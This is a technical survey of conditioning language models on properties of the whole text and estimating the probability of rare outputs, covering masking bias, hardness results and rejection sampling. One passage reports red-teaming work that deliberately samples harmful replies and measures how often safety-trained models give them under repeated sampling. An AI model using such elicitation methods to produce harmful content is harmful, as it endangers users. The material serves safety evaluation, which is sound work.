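# Conditioning a language model on a property of the whole text, and estimating rare outputs

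## What it means to condition a language model on a property of the whole text

A language model is a probability distribution over texts. Conditioning it on a property means keeping only the texts that have the property and rescaling their probabilities to sum to one. The property may be a polite tone, a favourable opinion of a film, or advice that would help someone build a bomb. Most of the difficulty arises because language models write from left to right in small pieces, while these properties belong to the finished text. Estimating how often a model would produce a rare kind of text involves the same difficulty, because the rescaling divides by that frequency.

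### Tokens and the chain rule

The pieces are tokens: words, fragments of words and punctuation marks from a fixed list, the vocabulary. The vocabulary of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 50,257 of them. Given the tokens so far, the prefix, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next, including a special token that ends the text. Re, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials*, write the probability of a complete text y, consisting of the tokens y1 to yn, as a product:

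p(y) = p(y1) × p(y2 | y1) × … × p(yn | y1 … yn−1) × p(end | y1 … yn)

This is the chain rule of probability, and it holds for any distribution over sequences. It is useful here because each factor takes little compute, since one pass through the network gives the probabilities of all possible next tokens. The computer can draw a text without planning ahead, by drawing a first token, then each later token given the ones before it, until it draws the end token.

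The model p, called the base model, stays fixed throughout. A prompt is the start of the prefix. Conditioning on a prefix takes no extra work, as Pachet and Roy (2026) note in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*, because generation starts from the prefix and continues as usual.

Putting an instruction in the prompt is different from conditioning. A model told to be polite samples from its distribution over texts that come after such an instruction. Some of those texts will be rude, and the polite ones may not appear in the same relative proportions as they would without the instruction. Pachet and Roy make the same complaint about systems that write rhymed or metrical lines on request. The lines are often good, but the procedures usually distort the model's conditional distribution, and in general nobody knows which acceptable texts they can still produce. This bias comes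 from the computation, not from slanted training data.

### The verifier and the target event

Conditioning on a property, or attribute, requires a verifier, which is a function that takes a finished text and returns 1 if the text has the attribute and 0 if it does not. The verifier is usually a neural classifier. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (Ahmed, Belem and colleagues, 2025) defines the target event A as the set of all texts for which the verifier returns 1. The probability P(A) is the sum of p(y) over every text y in A.

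Many classifiers return a graded score, which a cut-off turns into a yes-or-no label. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) defines its target event as all texts that score above a threshold. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used a judge model that gives replies one of five scores from 0 to 1, and they counted a reply as harmful if it scored 0.75 or higher. One can instead treat the score as the probability that the text has the attribute, which leads to a softer target than A.

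The target event A includes texts that the verifier flags by mistake, and when the attribute is rare, these can outnumber the texts that truly have it. Suppose that one text in 100,000 is truly harmful and that the verifier wrongly flags one harmless text in 10,000. Then about ten of every eleven texts in A are false alarms, and a perfect sampler will produce them in that proportion.

With A in hand, the conditioned distribution is short to write:

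p(y | A) = p(y) / P(A) if y is in A, and 0 otherwise

Conditioning preserves the base model's relative probabilities among the texts in A. If the base model assigns one polite reply three times the probability of another, so does the conditioned distribution. This is a stricter requirement than producing some polite reply, or the politest one. Ahmed and colleagues read the formula as a procedure: list every possible text, remove those that fail the verifier, and rescale the probabilities of the rest. They call it simple and impractical.

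### The next-token formula

A model that writes token by token needs the same distribution in token-by-token form. Let h(prefix) be the continuation probability, the chance that a text with this prefix, continued by the base model, ends up in A. The chance that the next token is v and that the text ends up in A is p(v | prefix) × h(prefix, v). Dividing by the chance that it ends up in A at all gives

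p(next | prefix, A) = p(next | prefix) × h(prefix, next) / h(prefix)

So the base model's probability for each token is scaled up or down in proportion to how much that token changes the probability of success. Multiplying the formula over all the tokens in a text confirms that it is exact. Each h in a numerator cancels with the same h in the next denominator, leaving p(y) times the verifier's output on y, divided by the h of the empty prefix, which is P(A).

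*Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) identifies the formula as a case of Doob's h-transform, a construction from Markov chain theory for conditioning a random process on where it will finish. The function h is the value function in Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, the expected attribute probability in Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck (2025), *TRACE Back from the Future*, and, up to a constant factor, the optimal twist function in Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*.

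The formula moves the entire difficulty into h. By definition h(prefix) is a sum over all continuations, each weighted by its probability under the base model and by the verifier's verdict on the result. It also obeys a recursion, which Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) write out in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*:

h(prefix) = sum over all tokens v of p(v | prefix) × h(prefix, v)

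For a finished text, h is 1 if the text has the property and 0 if it doesn't. The recursion doesn't reduce the computation on its own, because it must still reach every finished text before it can work backwards. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, there are 50,257^10, or about 10^47, texts of only ten tokens. The value of h for the empty prefix equals P(A), as Yang and colleagues point out, so computing h exactly would also solve the counting problem.

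The recursion saves computation for some models. In a Markov model with finitely many states, all prefixes that lead to the same state have the same distribution over continuations, so a table with one row per state can replace the tree of continuations. In a general language model, the next token may depend on the whole prefix, and Pachet and Roy prove that no such shortcut works for these models in general.

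### Constraints on tokens and constraints on meaning

A ban on a certain word is a constraint on tokens. A program can enforce it by tracking only the last few tokens, and once the word appears, the text has failed regardless of what follows. The rules of a programming language are harder to track, but a parser can also check them from left to right. Ahmed and colleagues call such constraints syntactic and contrast them with semantic ones, such as toxicity, politeness or sentiment. Their example of a semantic constraint is the remark "he's got some attitude!", whose snide tone doesn't come from any single token.

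A verifier for tone is non-decomposable, meaning that its score on a prefix does not determine its score on the finished text. "The service was unforgettable" is praise if followed by "and we went back the following evening", but sarcastic if followed by "and so was the food poisoning". Ahmed and colleagues also know of no efficient way to update a neural verifier's result on a prefix by examining only the next token.

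Scores on unfinished texts carry some information. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) tested a reward model, a network that rates replies by how much people would like them, on 50 prompts. The model's scores for partial replies correlated with its final scores, and more strongly as the replies grew. However, *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) cites a proof that a reward model trained only on complete texts can give arbitrary scores to partial ones. Both can be true, because scores can correlate over many replies and still be badly wrong on particular prefixes. Permanently discarding a prefix requires a sound check, one that never rejects a prefix that could still succeed. Learned scores generally offer no such guarantee, as *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) stresses. Conditioning requires h, the average verdict over the texts a prefix may become, which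 differs from the score a verifier gives when it treats the prefix as a finished text.

Conditioning on a constraint can be hard even when the constraint is on tokens rather than meaning. Checking whether a line has exactly twelve syllables is trivial, but the chance that a half-written line will end up with twelve depends on everything the model might write next. Ahmed and colleagues give the example of a text that must end in the word "love". The probability of meeting that constraint is again a sum over an exponential number of texts. With a constraint on meaning, both the model and the verifier are sources of difficulty, and a constraint on tokens removes only the second.

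### Why ruling out dead ends is not enough

The standard tool for enforcing constraints on tokens is a mask. At each step, the software sets the probability of any token that would rule out a valid text to zero and rescales the others. Widely used programs such as XGrammar, SynCode and Outlines work this way. If the mask is exact, every finished text is valid. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) points out that this guarantee covers which texts the decoder can emit, not which ones the model makes likely.

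A small example shows how far apart the two can be. Let the first token be X with probability 0.9 or Y with probability 0.1. After X, one continuation in a thousand has the attribute. After Y, half of them do. Then

P(A) = 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.0509

and the share of X among successful texts is 0.0009 / 0.0509, or 1.8%. A mask changes nothing at the first step, because success is still possible after either token.

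| First token | Base model | h after this token | Masking | Correct conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90% | 0.001 | 90% | 1.8% |
| Y | 10% | 0.5 | 10% | 98.2% |

After the masked model samples X, the mask keeps blocking dead ends, so the model has to produce one of the few valid continuations. Every text it finishes passes the verifier, but texts that begin with X are about fifty times too common. Inspecting texts one at a time would not reveal this.

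*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) works through an example. A model writes five binary digits, each 0 or 1 with equal chance, and the grammar accepts 00000 and all sixteen strings that begin with 1. These seventeen strings are equally likely, so each should have probability 1/17. Under masking, the first digit is 0 half the time and the mask then forces four more zeros, so 00000 appears with probability 1/2. The recursion halves h for each zero still needed, so h is 1/16 after a first 0 and 1 after a first 1. The next-token formula therefore changes the first digit's probabilities from 1/2 each to 1/17 for 0 and 16/17 for 1, and no later step needs correcting.

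*Attention Meets Reachability* proves that masking and conditioning agree at a given prefix exactly when h is the same after every permitted token. A toy model from Rohatgi and colleagues meets this condition. It writes the letters a, b and c uniformly at random, and the attribute is the absence of c. With k letters left, h is (2/3)^k for every prefix without c. Since h is the same after a or b, masking c gives the correct conditional distribution. Real models rarely meet the condition. Some openings make a banned word likely later, but a mask has no effect until the word is about to appear. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026) describes this kind of masking as part of systems in large-scale use, whose users assume that the output follows the model's distribution over valid texts.

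When the constraint is on meaning, such as requiring the text to be snide, the mask fails for a simpler reason. Almost any opening can still lead to a snide text, so the mask rules out almost nothing and the masked model is nearly the same as the base model.

### Tilted distributions

Where the verifier returns a probability or a score, one can weight texts by it instead of cutting off at a threshold. Let τ(y) be any non-negative weight on complete texts. The tilted distribution is

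p(y) × τ(y) / Z, where Z = sum over all texts y of p(y) × τ(y)

Z is the normalising constant. If τ is 1 when A holds and 0 otherwise, the tilted distribution is the conditioned distribution and Z is P(A). The next-token formula is the same as before, except that h is now the average of τ over the continuations of a prefix.

A common choice is τ(y) = exp(r(y)/β), where r is a reward and the positive number β sets how strongly it counts. At β = 0.5, one extra point of reward multiplies a text's weight by about 7.4. As Rohatgi and colleagues explain, this tilt gives the optimal distribution for a standard method of training models on human preferences. That method maximises the average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the base model, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another. A tilted sampler thus has the same target distribution as this training, but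 leaves the model unchanged.

For rare attributes, conditioning on a classifier's verdict can give very different texts from weighting by its score. Suppose a toxicity classifier gives every toxic text a score of 1 and every ordinary text a score of 0.01, and one text in 10,000 is toxic. A threshold at 0.5 yields only toxic texts. Weighting by the score yields only about 1% toxic texts, because ordinary texts are so common that their combined weight is about 100 times that of the toxic ones. Z is therefore about 0.0101, while P(A) is 0.0001. Someone who wants to generate or count toxic texts has to use the threshold or a much steeper weight.

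### Two tasks

Given these definitions, the remaining tasks are to draw texts from the conditioned or tilted distribution and to estimate its normalising constant. Zhao and colleagues treat these as two halves of one inference problem. For any text y in A, p(y) divided by p(y | A) equals P(A), so a sampler that drew from the exact conditioned distribution and computed the probability of its draw would also give P(A). An approximate method may do one task well but not the other. A sampler may produce plausible texts without giving a usable probability for them, and a good estimate of P(A) may rest on a handful of near-identical texts that are no use as a sample.

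People sample conditioned texts mostly to steer a model without retraining it. Weng and colleagues steered models away from toxic language, imitated 76 real or fictional personalities from a few hundred examples each, and generated texts with attributes that rarely occur together, such as being political but not toxic. Zhao and colleagues generated reviews of varied sentiment and filled gaps in the middle of a text. They also deliberately conditioned on bad behaviour, because samples of a model's undesirable outputs help in training it to be harmless and in red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its faults.

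Estimating P(A) matters because deployed models answer so many queries. Angell and colleagues note that a model which answers a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful reply, will give about one harmful reply a day on average. Liu and colleagues cite 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT, at which the same rate means about 2,500 harmful replies a day. A test that looks at one reply per question is very unlikely to catch such events. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests, without any trick wording, to five safety-trained models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave one reply per request, choosing the most probable token at each step, the judge found harm on 1.6% of the requests. Over 10,000 random replies to each request, it found at least one harmful reply on 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. With so many replies per request, the judge's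 occasional false alarms will account for some of the increase, but the rates of harmful replies plainly could not be estimated from the single replies.

A successful red-teaming attack shows that a model can fail on some input, but, as Yang and colleagues observe, it does not establhow often the model fails. They hold the input fixed and ask for the probability of failure over the model's random sampling, because developers can use it to judge whether the remaining risk is tolerable and where to direct human oversight.

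## Deciding whether exact conditioning is possible

Exact conditioning requires the continuation probability h, and the h of the empty prefix is P(A). Pachet and Roy show that no general method is likely to compute these values quickly. They construct a language model for which P(A) gives the answer to a counting problem known to be hard, even though the attribute only requires the finished text to have a certain length.

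### A language model that counts solutions

The counting problem concerns logical formulas over variables v1 to vm, each either true or false. A formula such as "(v1 or v2) and (not v1 or v3)" joins clauses with "and", and each clause joins variables or their negations with "or". An assignment gives each variable a value, and it satisfies the formula if it makes the formula true. SAT is the problem of deciding whether any assignment satisfies a given formula, and #SAT ("sharp SAT") is the problem of counting the assignments that do.

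For a given formula, Pachet and Roy's model writes a text as follows:

1. It writes m bits, each 0 or 1 with probability 1/2. The bits encode an assignment, with 1 for true and 0 for false.
2. If the assignment satisfies the formula, the model ends the text at once, with probability 1.
3. If not, it writes one of two filler tokens, each with probability 1/2, and then ends the text.

Every next-token probability is cheap to compute, because checking one assignment against a formula is quick. Drawing texts from this model is therefore fast. Now let the attribute be that the text ends immediately after the m bits. Each assignment has probability 1/2^m, so

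P(A) = (number of satisfying assignments) / 2^m

For example, the assignments 01, 10 and 11 satisfy the formula "v1 or v2" and 00 does not, so P(A) is 3/4. The continuation probability is 1 after a first bit of 1 and 1/2 after a first bit of 0. The next-token formula therefore raises the probability that the first bit is 1 from 1/2 to 2/3. This is correct because two of the three satisfying assignments begin with 1.

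Listing every assignment is easy for two variables but infeasible for 300, which have about 2 × 10^90 assignments. A program that quickly computed P(A) for every model of this kind would also quickly count the solutions of every formula.

A program can check the attribute just by counting tokens, so it is a regular constraint, one that a finite automaton can check from left to right. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states and no other memory. If every token counts as one syllable, requiring a certain number of syllables is the same constraint, so exact metre is at least as hard. Filling a gap before a fixed ending is also at least as hard. In this model, a text with a satisfying assignment has probability 1/2^m and every other text has half that, so even finding the single most probable text would solve SAT.

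### What NP-hard and #P-hard mean

Complexity theorists call a method efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size, such as its square or cube. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that an efficient method can solve. NP contains those whose proposed solutions an efficient method can check, as with SAT. A problem is NP-hard if an efficient method for it would yield an efficient method for every problem in NP. Most researchers believe that no NP-hard problem has an efficient method, which is equivalent to P and NP being different, but nobody has proved it.

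The class #P contains the corresponding counting problems, where the task is to find how many solutions would pass the check. A problem is #P-hard if an efficient algorithm for it would give an efficient algorithm for every problem in #P. Counting is at least as hard as deciding, because a count of zero means that no solution exists. Counting can be hard even when deciding is trivial. For example, if every clause in a formula has the form "v1 or v2", with no negations, then making all the variables true satisfies it, but counting its satisfying assignments is #P-hard.

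Pachet and Roy's class of models contains every model that has a reasonably short description and computes its next-token probabilities in polynomial time. Computing P(A) exactly for this class is #P-hard, because multiplying P(A) by 2^m gives the count.

### Structure in the model and in the verifier

In that construction the attribute is trivial and the model causes all the difficulty. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the difficulty of conditioning to a lack of structure in the model, the verifier or both. For the model, they cite a 1993 result by Dan Roth on the intractability of probabilistic inference. If tokens were independent, finding the probability that a text ends in "love" would take a single look-up. But independent tokens produce gibberish, so a useful model needs some dependence between tokens, which makes such probabilities harder to compute.

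Geh, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Where is the signal in tokenization space?*, found that this difficulty arises even in computing the probability of a given string. The Llama 2 tokeniser splits "Tokens" into "Tok" and "ens", but the model could also produce the word as "Tok", "en" and "s". The paper's abstract has more than 10^267 possible tokenisations. A compact diagram can represent them all, and a program can count them in time proportional to the number of edges in the diagram. But adding up their probabilities under a general language model is #P-hard, because the model depends on the whole prefix, even though the attribute itself has a convenient structure.

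The verifier alone can also make the problem hard. Software can compile many constraints on tokens into a graph that reuses the solutions of shared subproblems, which lets it sum over exponentially many texts at once. But for a neural verifier, Ahmed and colleagues cite a 2020 result by Shi and others that compiling even a single neuron is NP-hard. A neuron in its simplest form adds up weighted inputs and fires if the total reaches a threshold. Suppose the tokens are independent fair bits and the attribute is that the neuron fires. P(A) is then the fraction of all subsets of the weights whose sum reaches the threshold. Computing it exactly is the counting form of the knapsack problem, which is #P-hard. A table of running totals gives the answer quickly when the weights are small whole numbers, but when they are large, the number of possible totals can double with each token, making the table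 as long as the list of texts. A real toxicity classifier has many thousands of neurons, and people use it with a model whose tokens are far from independent.

### Cases with an exact answer

*Tractable Hierarchical Control of Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) defines a model as tractable if it can compute the total probability of the texts that satisfy a constraint exactly and in polynomial time. This is possible for a few combinations of model and constraint.

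A fixed prefix is the easiest property to condition on exactly, because generation can start from it. P(A) is the product of the prefix's next-token probabilities. Pachet and Roy extend this to every constraint that depends only on a bounded number of opening tokens, since the rest of the text can't affect whether the constraint is met.

If tokens are independent, exact conditioning is possible for any constraint that applies to each position separately, such as a list of permitted words for each position. The conditional distribution at each position is the original one restricted to the permitted words and rescaled to sum to 1. The probability that a text satisfies the constraint, P(A), is the product over positions of the total probability of the permitted words.

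The most useful case is a finite-state model with a regular constraint. The table that replaces the tree of continuations then needs one entry for each combination of model state, automaton state and number of tokens left.

Consider a model that writes four letters, each a or b. The first is a fair choice, and each later letter repeats the one before it with probability 0.9. The attribute is that the text contains exactly one b. Working backwards from the end, a program computes the chance of success for each last letter, number of b's so far and number of letters left. After a first a, with three letters left and one b still to come, the chance is 0.099. After a first b, the remaining letters must all be a, and the chance is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081. This gives

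P(A) = 0.5 × 0.099 + 0.5 × 0.081 = 0.09

The conditioned model begins with b with probability 0.0405 / 0.09, or 45%. The later probabilities come from the same table. The b comes last with probability 45% and in each middle position with probability 5%, because a b in the middle requires two switches of letter rather than one. For texts of n letters, the table needs at most 4n entries, while there are 2^n possible texts.

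*Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks* (2026) uses this kind of table to sample collections of strings from an automaton so that a chosen event occurs exactly N times across each collection. The program first draws the number of occurrences for each string. It then writes each string step by step, looking up at every state the probability that the rest of the string will contain exactly the occurrences still needed.

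A neural language model with a limited context window is technically a finite-state model, but it has too many states for this to help in practice. GPT-2 reads at most 1,024 tokens at a time, which allows about 10^4,800 different full windows. A common compromise is to compute the sum over possible continuations with a hidden Markov model, a small finite-state model trained to imitate the language model, and accept the resulting error.

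| Base model | Attribute | Exact P(A) |
|---|---|---|
| Any language model | Starts with given words | Easy |
| Independent tokens | Uses permitted words at each position | Easy |
| Finite-state | Any regular constraint | Easy, if both have few states |
| Independent tokens | Makes a single neuron fire | #P-hard |
| General language model | Has a given length | #P-hard |
| General language model | Spells a given string | #P-hard |

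### What the theorems leave open

A hardness theorem about a class of inputs guarantees only that some of them are hard. Pachet and Roy treat the model as part of the input, so their result rules out a fast method that works for every model in the class, unless every counting problem in #P is easy. It doesn't establish that a given Llama model is hard to condition on politeness. No known theorem settles that case, and it is hard to see how to prove it either way because the neural network has no visible structure.

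Most of the strings that Geh and colleagues studied were much easier than the worst case. For short strings, they could add up the probabilities of every tokenisation, and the total was practically the same as the probability of the standard tokenisation alone. For longer strings, they had to estimate the total, and none of their estimates was meaningfully higher than the standard tokenisation's probability. There are rare exceptions, such as "Hypnopaturist", for which the standard tokenisation had only 0.04% of the probability and another had 99.48%. Using the standard tokenisation's probability in place of the total can therefore give a result that is too low by a factor of thousands, with no warning that the string is an exception.

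The theorems also concern exact values, and an exact sample may be easy to get when an exact probability is not. Take any formula F over m variables, add a new variable v0, and consider "v0 or F". One can write it in the usual clause form by adding v0 to every clause of F. Every assignment in which v0 is true satisfies the new formula, so

P(A) = 1/2 + (number of assignments that satisfy F) / 2^(m+1)

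Computing this number exactly is as hard as before, because the count for F can still be computed from it. But at least half of all texts now have the attribute, so drawing texts and discarding those without it takes at most two draws per success on average. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2024) points out that texts filtered this way follow the conditioned distribution exactly. Filtering does not require computing the hard continuation probabilities. Pachet and Roy's claim that exact sampling requires them is true only of samplers that rescale the next-token probabilities from left to right.

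Filtering fails when the attribute is rare, since it takes 1/P(A) draws on average. Approximating P(A) is also hard then. A program that could always estimate P(A) to within a factor of two would solve SAT, because it would return zero for a formula without solutions and a positive number for any other formula. Estimating P(A) with a bounded relative error is therefore NP-hard in general. This also holds for ordinary networks, which never assign a probability of exactly zero. If the model ended the text after a failed assignment with a probability far below 1/2^m, instead of zero, the estimates for the two kinds of formula would still differ greatly.

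Such a formula may have a single solution among 2^m assignments, which makes P(A) about 10^-90 for 300 variables. An attribute that one text in a hundred has is never this hard to estimate, because a few tens of thousands of draws are enough for any model and verifier. Between these extremes, the difficulty depends on whether the model and verifier have structure that a method can exploit. Some counts that are #P-hard to compute exactly are easy to approximate in every case. For example, randomised algorithms can estimate the knapsack count for a single neuron to within any chosen percentage in polynomial time.

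### The refuted Exponential Time Hypothesis

NP-hardness doesn't determine how long the hard cases take. To get a lower bound, many authors assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999. The hypothesis is that, for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT, the version of SAT with three variables or negated variables in each clause, takes at least 2^(cn) steps on some formulas with n variables. If this is true, exact conditioning of Pachet and Roy's model also takes exponential time in the worst case.

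In October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated proof that the hypothesis is false, with a version that a computer has checked. Anthropic published its own proof soon afterwards. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow describes the result in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). For clauses of any fixed maximum length, OpenAI's algorithm decides whether a formula has a solution, and also counts the solutions, in a time of roughly

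2^(constant × n × log log n / √(log n))

The fraction that multiplies n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so no fixed c can work. Simpler proofs followed. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) describes one of them as an 18-page paper by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass. Because the algorithm counts solutions, it applies directly to P(A) in Pachet and Roy's model when the clauses are short. Conditioning may still require exponential time, but an argument that it does now needs a basis other than the hypothesis.

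The NP-hardness and #P-hardness results still hold, because they don't depend on the hypothesis. A reduction shows that one problem is at least as hard as another, regardless of how long either takes to solve. Fortnow notes in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that P versus NP remains unsolved.

The algorithm also doesn't make conditioning faster in general. Fortnow explains that it gives no new results for problems such as the travelling salesman, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables. The same obstacle applies to language models, because a next-token step or a verifier may carry out any efficient computation, and writing that computation as short clauses takes extra variables for its intermediate results.

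Even for plain 3-SAT the gain is purely theoretical. With base-2 logarithms and without the constant, the shrinking fraction is still 0.97 for a million variables and falls to one half only at 2^256 variables. Szeider calculates from the algorithm's settings, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, that the better of its two versions goes beyond trying every assignment only for inputs with at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

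### Whether another left-to-right model could do the job

All these results concern computation with the base model. A new left-to-right model built to produce the conditioned distribution directly may be unable to represent it. In *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives*, Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021) showed that such models cannot represent every distribution, because they do only polynomial-time computation for each next-token probability. More training data doesn't remove this limit.

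Kim and colleagues adapted the argument to conditioning. Their base model writes a logical formula, or another instance of an NP-hard problem, followed by a candidate solution. The verifier checks the solution, so the conditioned distribution contains only formulas paired with solutions that work. Suppose an efficient left-to-right model had exactly this distribution. Multiplying its next-token probabilities along the text of a formula would give a positive number if the formula has a solution and zero otherwise, so the model could be used to solve SAT efficiently. No such model exists unless P equals NP.

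This argument depends on the new model having to handle every formula. If the formula is fixed and has a single solution, the conditioned distribution consists of one text, and a tiny model can represent that distribution perfectly by memorising the text. The hard part is finding the text, so a suitable model may exist for a particular prompt and attribute even though no efficient training procedure would find it.

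The arguments of Lin and Kim apply to models that compute their next-token probabilities. A program might draw the next token correctly without computing its probability, just as filtering draws from the conditioned distribution without computing P(A). *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2026) proves limits for these programs too. Its sequential samplers are polynomial-size circuits that draw each token after reading the tokens so far, and in the basic version they have no other memory.

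The obstacle comes from one-way functions. Such a function f is easy to compute, but given f(x) for a random x, no efficient method finds a matching input except with negligible probability. Cryptography depends on one-way functions, although nobody has proved that they exist. Arnon and colleagues consider a text that consists of f(x) followed by x, where x is n random bits. A left-to-right sampler would have to write f(x) first and then find an input that matches it.

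Conditioning a very simple model produces this text. The base model outputs 2n independent fair bits, and the verifier accepts if f maps the second half to the first. Each of the 2^n acceptable texts has the same probability, so the conditioned distribution is exactly that of f(x) followed by x for a uniformly random x, and P(A) is 1/2^n.

The proof turns a good sampler into a method for inverting f. The sampler receives f(x) as its prefix and writes the rest. If its distribution were within log n bits of the correct one in Kullback–Leibler divergence, the rest would be a valid input with probability at least 1/n. Because f is one-way, no efficient sampler can do this for long texts. Every efficient left-to-right sampler therefore differs from the correct distribution by more than log n bits on long texts, so the theorem excludes many approximate samplers as well as exact ones. The difficulty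 arises for random inputs, not just a few contrived ones.

The task is easy if done in a different order, by drawing x, computing f(x), and putting f(x) in front. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) gives a more familiar example, a number followed by its prime factors. A program can pick two large primes and multiply them, but a left-to-right model must write the product first and then factor it.

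Arnon and colleagues also give a general criterion, based on earlier work by Salil Vadhan and Colin Jia Zheng. It measures the difference between how random each next token looks to an efficient observer who sees the prefix and how random it really is. An efficient left-to-right sampler without memory can approximate a distribution exactly when this difference, added up over the text, is small. For example, after f(x), the bits of x look partly random to any efficient observer, even if only one x produces that value.

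A model that first writes private notes can get around the obstacle by drawing x in the notes and then writing f(x) and x for the reader. The probability of the visible text then becomes a sum over all the notes that could have led to it, which may again be intractable. Changing the order can also help with formulas and their solutions. If the base model picks a formula's clauses at random, one can choose an assignment first and then write only clauses that it satisfies. But once a prompt contains the formula, finding any acceptable continuation means solving it, and neither notes nor a different order makes that easy in general.

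## Sampling and filtering, and what it costs when the property is rare

Rejection sampling draws texts from a base model and keeps only those that pass a verifier. It works with any base model and any verifier. When a text fails, the program discards all of it and starts again from the prompt.

### Why rejection sampling is exact

A particular text y in A comes out on the first draw with probability p(y). It comes out on the second draw if the first one fails, which has probability (1 − P(A)) × p(y), and so on. Adding up all the draws gives

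p(y) × [1 + (1 − P(A)) + (1 − P(A))² + …] = p(y) / P(A)

The accepted texts follow the conditioned distribution. The derivation assumes only that the draws are independent, so it holds whether a neural sarcasm classifier or a grammar checks for the property. The average number of draws per accepted text is 1/P(A), where P(A) is the probability that a draw has the property, and *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (2025) gives the corresponding expected running time.

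The number of draws needed varies a lot around this average. If P(A) is 10^-4, the average is 10,000 draws, but one time in twenty it takes more than 30,000. As *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) points out, no fixed number of draws guarantees a success. After 30,000 failures, someone who doesn't know P(A) also can't tell whether the attribute is rare or impossible.

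A sound check on prefixes saves some of this work by letting the program abandon a text as soon as it can no longer succeed. The program must then restart from the beginning, because redrawing only the offending token would be masking, and would distort the distribution in the same way. Adaptive versions also record what has failed and avoid drawing it again, while still sampling exactly. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (2025) tested two of them on generating inputs that expose bugs in software. In some cases the older one still rejected more than 99% of its draws after 1,000 samples, while the newer one reduced the rate to between 70% and 95% after 100. Such records help little when the property is a tone, because almost any prefix could still succeed.

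Rejection sampling also works for tilted distributions if the weight τ has a known upper limit M. The program keeps each text with probability τ(y)/M, so each accepted text takes M/Z draws on average. For example, if τ(y) = exp(r(y)/β), with rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, then M is about 22,000. If high rewards are so rare that Z stays close to 1, each accepted text takes about 22,000 draws.

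### Best-of-n

In papers on training models from human feedback, "rejection sampling" usually refers instead to best-of-n, which draws n texts and keeps the one with the highest score, or to keeping the top few, as *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* notes. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the usual next step, which is to train the model further on the texts that scored best.

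Best-of-n always draws n samples and returns one of them. With a yes-or-no verifier and ties broken at random, it is rejection sampling with a limit of n draws. The returned text follows the conditioned distribution if at least one draw has the attribute, and otherwise lacks the attribute. When P(A) is 10^-4 and n = 100, all the draws lack it 99% of the time.

With a graded score, the result follows a different distribution even when it has the attribute. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive its exact form for the case in which no two texts have the same score. Let F(y) be the probability that a draw from the base model scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. Best-of-n returns y if all n draws score no higher than y and at least one of them is y, so its probability is

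F(y)^n − F⁻(y)^n

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) has an example with three possible outputs, here called a, b and c. Suppose an output has the attribute if it scores above 0.1.

| Output | Score | Base model | Conditioned | Best of 10 | Best of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.016 | 75% | 0% | 5.6% | 0.0% |
| b | 0.164 | 20% | 80% | 54.2% | 7.7% |
| c | 0.820 | 5% | 20% | 40.1% | 92.3% |

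Conditioning keeps b four times as common as c, as in the base model. Best-of-n shifts probability towards c as n grows, and no value of n gives the conditioned shares. Best of 10 doesn't match any tilted distribution either. A tilt steep enough to match its ratio of b to a would give c almost all the probability. They differ because best-of-n uses only the ranking of the scores, while a tilt also depends on the gaps between them.

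The distortion can be large. When scores vary continuously, best-of-n multiplies the probability of a text by n × F(y)^(n−1), as *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) shows. Suppose the attribute is scoring in the top 10% and n is 100. Conditioning makes every qualifying text ten times as likely. Best-of-n instead makes the highest-scoring texts 100 times as likely and those that only just qualify about 1/300 as likely.

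Best-of-n also doesn't move far enough from the base model when the attribute is rare. Many papers give its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the base model as log n − (n−1)/n, but Beirami and colleagues prove that this is only an upper bound. With two equally likely outputs, for example, the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, however large n is. For n = 1,000 the bound is 5.9, while the conditioned distribution for an attribute with probability 10^-4 has a divergence of log(10,000), or 9.2. Ahmed and colleagues warn that for very improbable constraints, the number of samples that best-of-n needs can grow exponentially.

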